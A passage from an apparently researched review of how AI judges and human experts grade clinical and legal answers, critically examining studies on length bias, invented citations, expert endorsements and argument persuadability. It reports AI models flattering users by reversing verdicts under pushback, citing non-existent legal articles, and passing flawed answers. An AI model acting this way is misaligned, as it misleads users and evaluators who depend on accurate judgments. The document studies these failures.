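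Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may also have contributed to the errors, but they don't say how often their inspection found a response that failed to do what it was meant to do. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, so a response that "meets" one of them is a bad response, which could easily confuse a small judge. Other criteria cover things like repetitiveness, and an answer can violate those without being medically wrong. The 39.6% is therefore only a rough proxy for how often judges accept wrong clinical answers.

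The paper used only one judge, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. A stronger judge might do far better on the same pairs, so the paper's claim that its findings do not reflect a limitation of model capacity is hard to accept.

### Predicting the verdict from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues were mainly worried about the wording of the criteria. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model built for biomedical text, to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the conversation or the response. Across responses from four models, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected items) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer criteria and those containing words such as "fail" and "not" led to more rejections.

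Even a good judge's verdicts would be partly predictable in this way. A criterion that requires a specific drug and starting dose is harder to meet than one that calls for general advice, so anyone who read only the criteria could guess which would fail more often. Bagaria and colleagues accept that difficulty could explain the association, which is why they ran the reversals.

The reversed responses give little evidence that the criterion's wording determined the verdict. If it had, the judge would have tended to give both responses in a pair the same verdict. It did so in 44.4% of pairs, slightly less than the roughly 48% expected from unrelated verdicts, given how often the judge accepted each kind of response.

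In a further test, the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In nearly all the failures, the judge rejected the response under both versions of the criterion, and many of these rejections may have been correct. For example, a response that never mentions pregnancy fails whether the criterion requires it to say that a drug is safe in pregnancy or that it is unsafe. The judge accepted the response under both versions in only 0.8% of Gemma cases and 3.1% of Llama cases, so in this test it rarely made the error that lets wrong answers through.

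### Length

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compares 71 human experts with six language models as evaluators of free-text responses. The models strongly preferred AI-written responses, although they could not reliably identify them. The models' scores, unlike the experts', correlated with surface features such as length and variety of vocabulary.

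A correlation alone could mean that longer responses were better, so the researchers also altered the judge's internal activations, a technique called steering. They concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the preference for AI-written text. They then shuffled the responses so that each one appeared with the wrong question. Long responses kept high scores, while short ones did not.

The shuffling test comes close to measuring deference in a clinical setting, because a response to a different question is a wrong answer however well written. But it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long medical responses often include general advice, such as when to see a doctor, that suits many questions, while a two-sentence response is useless for a different question. A stricter version would pad the short responses without adding advice, then shuffle them.

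The result also seems to conflict with the image study by Cai and colleagues, where an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges stricter. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Those judges had to accept or reject one definite answer about an image, and an explanation about something else gave them a reason to reject it. A judge that scores the general quality of a free-text response has no single answer to test, so a mismatch may lower the score less.

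Newer judges also rank longer clinical answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 real questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. After controlling for which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared in the list, doubling its length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with an improvement of 1.7 to 3.0 places, depending on how many turns the judge saw.

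It is not known how much of that credit was undeserved. Completeness was one of the five criteria the judges scored, and a longer answer is more likely to be complete. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review, so there is no evidence on whether the long answers that ranked well contained errors. They note that the effect could come from added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both.

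Evidence from outside medicine partly supports the more charitable reading. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found that length influences judges' verdicts through the amount of information a response carries. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured only a small general preference for verbosity in recent judges, below 0.011 under a single pairwise prompt. If padding alone has little effect, long clinical answers probably benefit mostly from the information they add. That information can still mislead, as in the methotrexate example, where correct advice about folic acid and blood tests surrounds the fatal instruction.

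Readers in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when these were longer, but the length of AI replies made no significant difference. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies 1,471, so extra length may have helped only when a reply was too short to cover the question.

Length doesn't fully explain why judges like AI-written text either. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, each judge ranked its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them. For longer-than-usual answers, this self-preference was weaker on the physicians' questions but stronger in the simulated consultations. Something else in the answers must contribute, perhaps a shared style or shared views about treatment, and only the style would count as a surface cue.

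### Medical vocabulary

No published study appears to vary medical vocabulary alone. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues measured lexical diversity, which is how varied the words are rather than how technical.

In ordinary comparisons, answers that differ in vocabulary also differ in other ways. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI-written reply of about 290 words and a human reply of about 55. The AI reply got higher median ratings for accuracy, use of medical terminology and comprehensiveness. It was also more elaborately structured, so these human ratings can't show how much the terminology contributed.

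Medicine would be a good field for the missing experiment because many medical terms have an everyday equivalent that means the same thing. More precise wording often adds a claim, which is the problem Chen and colleagues had with their edits. An experimenter could take a wrong answer and replace "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" and "by mouth" with "PO", leaving the drug, dose and schedule unchanged. A separate version could add headings and bullet points. Until someone does this, the claim that AI judges give wrong clinical answers more credit for technical language is plausible but untested.

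### Separate scores for presentation and substance

If polish raises all of a judge's scores, a well-written text should get undeserved marks for accuracy as well as good marks for readability. An audit at a German university hospital partly tests this, because its AI judges scored these qualities separately. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six open-weight models with clinical experts on four sets of German texts.

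The table shows the average difference, on a five-point scale, between the experts' scores and those of gpt-oss-120b, which was given example judgments. Pakull and colleagues chose this judge because its scores agreed relatively well with the experts'.

| Criterion | Summaries of medical reports | Summaries of nursing records |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
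| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge overrated accuracy in both sets by about as much as it overrated presentation. This could happen if good presentation raised the accuracy score, but also if the judge simply missed errors that the experts noticed. The judge gave low marks for thoroughness, so it did not rate the answers highly on everything.

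The largest gap was for succinctness, where the judge scored the report summaries 1.31 points higher than the experts did. It scored them lower than the experts did for thoroughness. Its scoring therefore seems to have required more content and penalised wordiness less than the experts' scoring did. Pakull and colleagues connect this with the preference for longer text seen in other judges. On a busy ward, where staff need the key facts quickly, such a judge would favour the wrong summaries.

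*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* offers another hint that judges mix these qualities up. A panel of three judges scored 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency. The panel's scores for each quality correlated at 0.87 with experts' scores for the same quality and at 0.85 with their scores for the other qualities. The small difference suggests that the panel was measuring one overall quality, so a fluent summary would tend to score well for consistency too. However, a perfect judge would produce much the same figures if the best-written summaries were also the most consistent.

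When Pakull and colleagues asked judges to choose between a discharge summary written by a person and one written by a model, the judges chose the model's more often than experts did. The experts favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, while gpt-oss-120b favoured them in 66.3% and 33.7%. Of the six judges, MedGemma, which was adapted for medicine, favoured the model's summaries most strongly. Self-preference can't fully explain the results, because other judges favoured the model's summaries more than the model that wrote them did. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the judges all favour surface features typical of AI text, but they did not rewrite any summaries to test which features these might be.

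Pairwise judging also produced the weakest agreement with experts in the audit. *The Comparative Trap*, a study of judges in general use, found that comparing two texts side by side strengthens the preference for wordiness and an authoritative tone. This may explain the weak agreement, but the audit used different texts for each format, so the discharge summaries may have been harder to judge.

### Where judges agree with physicians

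Some clinical judges agree closely with physicians. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested one on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant. Two physicians independently classified each exchange into one of four categories, and a third helped settle disagreements when needed. The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of cases. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.852, where 1 is perfect. It accepted 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians called incorrect (9.8%) and rejected 50 of the 928 they called correct (5.4%).

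These error rates give a d′ of about 2.9, far above the 0.5 in the HealthBench reversal. The improvement can't be attributed to a stronger model alone, because the judge's prompt also included excerpts from approved guidance, a decision tree for reaching a verdict and worked examples, and the researchers had refined it on 132 simulated questions. If the prompt includes a guideline specifying "once weekly", a judge can catch the daily methotrexate dose by comparing two phrases, however the answer is laid out. Otherwise, it has to recall the correct schedule and also detect that the answer departs from it.

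The responses may have been easier to grade as well. A single assistant wrote them all, so their style probably varied little and had few chances to sway the judge. The physicians also counted a response as incorrect if the assistant had failed to find the relevant information. Such replies are easy to recognise, and the paper doesn't separate them from fluent, wrong advice. The false acceptance rate for fluent errors could therefore be higher than 9.8%.

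In a second example, described in the review *Artificial Authority*, Croxford and colleagues had o3-mini score summaries of patient records on nine defined qualities. Its scores agreed with clinicians' at 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. A summary can be checked against a document, as a guideline-based answer can.

Telling a judge which criteria to use does not seem to be enough by itself. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the judges' new rankings matched their earlier ones on 91.5% of pairs. The CLEVER study, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review*, told GPT-4o to rank answers by accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness, as a practising physician would, but its ratings still differed significantly from those of medical reviewers. In the German audit, adding detailed rules for each criterion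 made every model's scores less accurate, while example judgments helped most of the models.

Asking judges directly about errors also gives mixed results. In one part of that audit, the judges only had to mark whether a section of a letter to a cancer patient contained an error. They detected between 13% and 90% of serious errors, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that detected 90% also raised many false alarms.

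Omissions are as hard to catch in clinical answers as in proofs. An answer could give the correct weekly dose of methotrexate, leave out its dangerous interaction with the antibiotic trimethoprim, and still read well. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three judges could tell when answers to patients left out information the patients needed to stay safe. On answers whose omissions clinicians had marked, the judges' AUROC for separating complete from incomplete answers was between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. The best judge reached 0.66 on answers from HealthBench, but the reference labels there came from GPT-4.1 applying clinicians' criteria.

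More detailed instructions mostly made the judges stricter. When given example judgments and told to look for gaps, GPT-5 Mini caught 84% of the incomplete HealthBench answers, up from 68%, but its score for ranking complete answers above incomplete ones fell from 0.66 to 0.62. DeLucia and colleagues didn't vary how the answers were written, so polish may have had nothing to do with these failures.

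## Legal answers: cited authority and professional style

Statutes and court rulings largely determine the right answer to a legal question, whereas the right dose of methotrexate does not depend on who recommends it. If a statute gives bidders ten days to appeal, "ten days" is right because of the statute, and citing the statute is the proper way to support the answer. An AI judge is therefore right to give credit for a valid citation.

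The mistake is to give that credit without checking. Suppose an answer reads, "The landlord may keep the whole deposit if the tenant leaves early (*Marsh v Dunmore*, 2014)." Both the example and the case are invented. In a real answer, the cited case might not exist. It might not apply, perhaps because it concerned an office lease or because a later statute replaced the rule. Or it might say something else, such as that the landlord may keep only the unpaid rent. The sentence looks the same whether the citation is good or bad, so checking it requires knowledge of the source or a lookup.

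The effect of a made-up citation is easier to interpret in an experiment than that of most surface cues, because the citation adds a second error to a wrong answer. A good judge should therefore give the answer the same mark or a lower one. If the mark rises, the judge has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the correct mark.

### An exam for Polish procurement judges

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a public buyer wrongly rejected its bid. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam that includes writing a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small open-weight model trained mainly on Polish text. The models had the same time limit as the human candidates but, unlike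 them, could search a database of procurement law and past rulings.

The official examining committee marked the three judgments. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark them, with the marking criteria and an answer key in its prompt. To pass, a judgment needs at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. Each table cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1's judgment | Claude's judgment | Bielik's judgment |
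|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic, or wording of the ruling | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Style and language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee gave the zeros for legal provisions, and GPT-4o gave the 28s. The paper's text makes this unclear because it repeatedly refers readers to the table of GPT-4o's marks when discussing the committee's, but GPT-4o's original output, printed in the appendix, confirms it. The committee's and GPT-4o's marks in the row for logic or wording may not be comparable, because the paper describes the committee's mark as one for logical reasoning, while GPT-4o was told to assess how precise and enforceable the ruling was.

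On style and language, GPT-4o and the committee were only one point apart for both GPT-4.1's judgment and Claude's. On everything else, they were 50 and 59 points apart, respectively. GPT-4o would have passed all three judgments, while the committee failed them all. GPT-4o's totals spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's. GPT-4o ranked Claude's judgment first, while the committee preferred GPT-4.1's.

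The committee found that Claude's judgment misapplied several provisions and cited articles that do not exist, but GPT-4o's only criticism of the provisions it mentioned was that some were "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". GPT-4o could not have identified a made-up article from the answer key, which listed only the articles that the case required. It would have had to learn the statute in training, because its prompt did not include it. Similar errors occur in commercial legal research tools, for which *Hallucination-Free?*, a study that Karp and colleagues cite, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

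The key did expose other errors. The company in the case had submitted an incomplete document, and according to the key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing part. Bielik's judgment relied instead on Article 107(3), which it interpreted as forbidding such additions. GPT-4o described this as a "minor discrepancy" and awarded 28 of the 30 points. The committee said that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. According to Karp and colleagues, all three judgments also named a panel of three members, although the case called for one. The key covered that too, but none of GPT-4o's comments mentions it.

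GPT-4o thus missed some errors and excused at least one it had found, much as the judges of university-level proofs did. Its instructions may have contributed, since they were to check whether the required provisions "were included", and a judgment can include the right article and still misuse it.

Karp and colleagues conclude that the AI grader overvalued style and wordiness. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody varied the style of a text and marked it again, and ordinary leniency explains the marks at least as well. Bielik's judgment is some evidence against their conclusion. The committee said the text resembled a draft outline, was too terse to understand and lacked legal terminology, yet GPT-4o gave it 85 points. If a professional appearance had earned most of the marks, Bielik's judgment should have scored far below the other two.

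The study covers only three texts and one AI judge, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. It also didn't have GPT-4o mark any judgments by human candidates. GPT-4o might have given a good one the same 88, and only a higher mark, such as 95, would show that it could recognise competent legal work.

### The committee's first impression

Karp and colleagues report that at first the judgments looked formally correct and polished, and the committee, too, thought they were legally valid. Its members said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". On closer reading, they found the reasoning in the judgments inaccurate, inconsistent and often without any basis in law.

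The experts then corrected their first impression, which GPT-4o did not do. But the committee admitted to that impression only in a remark and recorded no marks before reading closely, so we can't tell how strong the impression was, how many members shared it or whether a hurried examiner would have passed the texts.

The format probably did more to create this impression than the language. GPT-4.1's judgment earned 18 of 20 points for construction, so it had most of the parts of a proper ruling. Karp and colleagues say the models did exceptionally well on style and language, but the committee gave them only 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and complained that even the better texts used legal terms imprecisely.

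The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because legal restrictions on releasing the exam questions ruled out a blind test. This might have made it stricter, but its members said the texts were so much worse than the human candidates' work that knowing the author made no difference. Bias is also unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, since anyone with the statute can check several of the errors, such as a reference to an article that does not exist.

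### Legal content and rhetorical form

Unlike the exam, which had an answer key, many disputes that reach the higher courts have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges then read the facts and one argument for each side, always by different advocates, and decided who should win. Some of the judges were the same model with different reasoning settings.

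This resembles pairwise judging, except that the model decides the dispute rather than grading the arguments. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, any advocate would beat any other about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that half:

persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / 2n

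n is the number of contests between advocates A and B. If A wins 75% of them, persuadability is 0.25. The first two columns of figures below show the results converted back into win rates for the more successful advocate in each pair. The last two come from follow-up tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Better advocate wins, average pair | Better advocate wins, most uneven pair | Verdict changes when the sides swap places | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
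|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 73 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61 | 72 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 67 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69 | 90 | 16 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70 | 82 | 26 | 93 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 63 | 58 | 82 |

A judge that decided by coin toss would show about 54% in the "average pair" column, because the formula counts chance differences between advocates as persuasion. All 20 judges were above that. With DeepSeek-chat as the judge, the party with the best advocate beat the party with the worst nine times out of ten.

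A low win rate for the better advocate can mean that the judge cannot tell the arguments apart. This is probably true of GPT-5-nano, which looks hardest to persuade by this measure but changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the two sides swapped places in the prompt. The one-sided test supports this reading. Each model decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time, whereas the large commercial models rarely did, which suggests that they had formed their own views. Even those models changed 11% to 18% of their verdicts when the sides swapped places, although the order of the arguments has no legal relevance.

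Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision in 55% of cases, instead of 11%, when the prompt was a conversation containing its earlier decision followed by a user's argument for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A developer who asks an AI judge to reconsider a verdict could run into the same problem.

A court is supposed to respond to better legal arguments, so a high win rate for the better advocate is a fault only if it comes from better writing. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two causes by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. The summary should have helped a weak advocate that lost because it had overlooked a good legal point, but made little difference to one that lost because it wrote badly.

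The summary made the judges less sensitive to the choice of advocate in 14 of 20 cases, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant. In a more direct test, each of two advocates argued against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. With the summary, GPT-4o won between 56% and 68% of the time, and GPT-5.1, which needed it less, won between 51% and 59%. Suttle and Lillis treat the eight results as independent and calculate a 0.4% probability that all would favour the summary by chance. But the judges appear to have read the same arguments, so the evidence is weaker than that.

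The judges were usually easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, and Suttle and Lillis reason that a model needs legal knowledge to recognise a strong legal argument, so the content of an argument should persuade it more where it knows more law. But there were only five cases from each country, and the American ones may have been more evenly balanced.

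Legal content therefore seems to have had some influence. The extent of the writing style's influence is unknown, because the study never presented the same argument in two styles.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of the advocates' arguments, each pair on the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the AI judges respond to something the graduates did not value.

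That inference rests on noisy ratings. The two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and they would have agreed on about 90 by chance. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other, but each figure could be off by about ten points by chance. The ratings could easily have missed a real weakness in GPT-4o's arguments. Experienced appeal judges might have agreed more often than two recent graduates did, although the appeals were chosen because such judges had disagreed about them.

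Suttle and Lillis also looked at which kinds of argument won. Arguments that opened with a precedent did better with most judges but worse with Gemini 3 Pro and with one setting of GPT-5.1. They warn that citing precedent may not be the reason for this, because a side with a strong precedent usually has a strong case. They do not report checking whether the precedents were real, so we can't tell from this result whether made-up precedents would have worked as well.

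### Answers labelled as an expert's

An answer can also gain authority from its stated author. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this on two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. In the prompt, the researchers labelled each text as the work of a human, a human expert in the field, a language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the labels and repeated the comparison.

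They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o and only on the Reddit answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 62 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 44. The plain "human" label had less effect, with corresponding counts of 54 and 47. Since the answers never changed, the expert label, the "unknown" label or both must have influenced some verdicts. The paper reports no results without labels, so we can't tell whether the expert label helped an answer or the "unknown" label hurt it.

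Dates had a larger effect than expertise. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42 times when the dates were reversed. Marioriyad and colleagues consider this a bias, and it probably is one when the answers are short stories. But ignoring dates would make a judge worse at assessing legal answers, because advice on tax or tenancy from 1950 is very likely out of date.

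The labels never appeared in either model's explanations of its verdicts, which referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness. Anyone auditing the models by reading these explanations would therefore have missed the effect.

The experiment did not measure deference to wrong answers, because nobody had marked the answers as right or wrong. The expert label may have mattered mostly in close calls, where it would do little harm. CALM's test of invented citations, described earlier, has the same limitation, and neither test used legal questions.

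### Invented citations attached to true and false claims

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) includes law, but it tests how models respond to claims rather than how they grade answers. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains about 220,000 prompts, each pairing a true or false claim from law, medicine, science or general knowledge with a real or invented citation. Seven models responded to the prompts. Another model, which was told whether each claim was true, then marked whether each response contained a false statement.

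Invented citations raised error rates most when the claims were true. GPT-5.4 mini gave false responses to 17.6% of true claims without a citation and 37.3% of those with an invented one. The rate rose from 32.1% to 47.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 13.0% to 16.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Khurana and colleagues describe these errors as denials of correct facts. If so, the citations made the models less likely to accept the claims, which is the opposite of deference. Some responses may also have rightly questioned the citation without denying the claim, and yes-or-no scoring could count these as denials.

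A model that deferred to citations would make more errors on false claims. Khurana and colleagues report that invented citations reduced these errors for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but increased them by up to 4.6 percentage points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. However, they use two baselines, one for all claims and one for claims of the same kind, and do not make clear which applies here. The choice can reverse the result. If Claude Haiku 4.5's reported drop of 6.5 points was measured against the baseline for all claims, its errors on false claims rose slightly, because it already made fewer errors on false claims than on true ones.

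Citations had the least effect on legal claims, and often no significant effect. How well the citation fitted the subject mattered more. DeepSeek V3.2 judged 7.0% of legal claims false when they had a legal citation and 35.7% when the citation came from another field. A legal claim that cites a medical journal looks odd, and the judges in the image study by Cai and colleagues also became stricter when an explanation belonged to a different question. A made-up case with a plausible name would not raise that suspicion, so it is more dangerous in practice.

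AuthorityBench covers only part of what a lawyer checks. It counts a citation as "real" if it exists, and half of its citations come from a different field from the claim. It can therefore show how models react to non-existent sources, but not whether they notice when a genuine source fails to support the claim. The Polish committee complained about misapplied provisions as well as non-existent ones.

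The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference. Invented citations to obscure journals and to leading ones produced similar error rates in every model.

### Endorsements from students and senior lawyers

A person's professional rank had a much larger effect than a journal's prestige. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) had 11 models answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, medicine and law, with an added line saying that a certain person thought the answer was, for example, B. For the law questions, taken from the LEXam exam collection, that person was an undergraduate law student, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel.

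Without an endorsement, Gemma 3 12B, one of the models, answered 46.0% of the law questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy rose or fell.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate law student | +28.4 | −14.7 |
| Third-year law student | +39.1 | −25.4 |
| Law clerk | +37.3 | −21.5 |
| Senior legal counsel | +52.2 | −39.7 |

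Gemma's accuracy fell to about 6% when a senior counsel endorsed a wrong answer. The endorsement gave no reasons, so only the speaker's rank can explain why the senior counsel had more influence than the third-year student. However, the clerk had slightly less influence than the student, so the effect did not increase with every step in rank.

Trust in the endorser does not explain some of the reported changes. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the law questions rose by 17.1 points when an undergraduate endorsed the right answer and by 15.8 points when an undergraduate endorsed a wrong one. Trusting a wrong hint cannot improve accuracy, so adding the endorsement must have changed how the model handled the question. The baseline without an endorsement is therefore a poor comparison for this model. Comparing endorsers of different rank, such as the student and the counsel, is safer because every prompt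 then includes an endorsement.

Mammen and colleagues also find that reasoning models are about as easily swayed as other models. This finding is hard to judge because they read each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so the reasoning models did not write out any reasoning before answering.

It is also debatable whether following the senior counsel was a mistake. A model that gets 46% of questions right by itself should usually defer to an experienced lawyer, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this lawyer was wrong as often as right. The lawyer's endorsements lowered Gemma's accuracy to 6% when they were wrong and raised it to 98% when they were correct. Deferring is much harder to justify on questions that a model can answer reliably.

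### How far these results apply to judges

*The Silent Judge*, CALM and Hwang and colleagues' study of persuasive remarks test AI judges, but none uses legal answers. AuthorityBench and the endorsement study include law, but they test models that respond to a claim or answer a question. AuthorityBench is closer to judging, because deciding whether to go along with a stated claim is similar to pointwise grading without a reference answer. In the endorsement study, the model had to pick an option itself, and it could reasonably treat the added line telling it which one to pick as advice. A judge is instructed to assess someone else's answer, and may have a reference answer that makes the endorsement irrelevant.

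When Hwang and colleagues tested actual AI judges, a claim of expert approval slightly raised some judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions but usually lowered GPT-4o's. We therefore can't use the fall from 46% to 6% in the endorsement study to estimate how many wrong legal answers a judge would accept on a senior lawyer's word. A judge can check the working in a mathematical solution and ignore the endorsement, but it often can't check a legal answer without the statute or the case. With legal answers, it may have more reason to rely on the endorser, and a wrong endorsement may be more likely to mislead it.

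An experimenter could measure the effect directly by giving judges the same wrong legal answer with no citation, with a made-up case, and with a real case that does not support it. Half of the judges would also receive the text of the relevant law. If citations raised acceptance only among judges without the text, those judges were trusting citations they could not check. If citations also raised acceptance among judges with the text, those judges were failing to check citations even when they could, as GPT-4o did when it was given the Polish answer key.

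## How often human experts accept the same kinds of wrong answer

The Polish examiners caught legal errors that GPT-4o missed or excused, but they had time to read closely and knew that AI had written the judgments. In a 2026 experiment, by contrast, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations that an AI system gave them about fictional patients.

Whether the rate at which human experts accept wrong answers is comparable with an AI judge's depends on the experts' task. An examiner who marks "Give an antihistamine first" right or wrong is grading an answer. An examiner who chooses between that answer and "Give adrenaline first" is expressing a preference. A doctor whose software suggests an antihistamine for a patient is deciding whether to follow advice. AI judges do the first two tasks but not the third, because they don't treat patients.

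Someone who acts on advice makes her own decision, and the advice can influence it in ways that don't arise when she only judges whether an answer is correct. It may save her the work of forming an opinion, or draw her attention to one finding and away from another. A bad decision after bad advice therefore doesn't show that she examined the advice and found it correct.

Expert mistakes are also hard to measure because experts usually supply the answer key. The mathematicians who graded the university-level proofs in QEDBench could not be counted as accepting a wrong proof, because a proof counted as wrong only if they failed it. Researchers can measure how often experts accept wrong answers only if the errors were planted or identified in some other way.

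### Grading clinical answers and proofs

The study closest to pointwise judging is *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients. Each description came with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, which the participant accepted or rejected. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong, as a physician had confirmed.

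The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50.0%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). That gives a discriminability d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion c of about −0.5, so they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent but leaned towards accepting. Without the 50 missing responses, which the researchers counted as rejections, the two error rates are 51.7% and 13.1%.

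The participants had good reason to be careful, because after each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. The first four recommendations were right. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Participants kept accepting wrong recommendations even after the feedback had shown that the system was unreliable. Half the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no time limit, but both groups accepted about half of the wrong recommendations. The two groups saw different cases, so this is only weak evidence that time pressure made no difference.

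Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. They trusted the wrong ones less, by 0.77 points on average after statistical adjustment, but still accepted half of them. Similarly, when GPT-5.2 Pro judged a proof, it identified a fatal flaw and still awarded half marks. However, the nurses' and physicians' ratings are averages over many people and cases, so they don't show that anyone recognised a particular error and accepted it anyway.

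The 50% is a false acceptance rate and doesn't measure deference. Nobody tested the same wrong recommendations in plainer or less assured wording, and a participant who accepted one may not have known it was wrong. Some exploratory results suggest that lack of knowledge played a part. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was larger among people with more than ten years' experience, and smaller on cases that participants found difficult.

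The sample also provides little evidence about physicians, because it included only nine and the paper doesn't report their acceptances separately. The nurses were judging diagnoses, which many nurses do not make alone, and nobody checked the participants' professional licences.

In an older study, people without medical training seem to have judged medical answers even less accurately. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a health website, and four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. When 96 members of the public read a selection, they called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of answers by doctors. Treating the low-accuracy answers as wrong and the high-accuracy ones as right gives a d′ of about 0.5,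 as poor as that of the small AI judge in the HealthBench reversal test.

The 87% is only roughly a false acceptance rate, because the "low accuracy" group includes answers that may not have been wrong. For example, an answer went into that group if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter.

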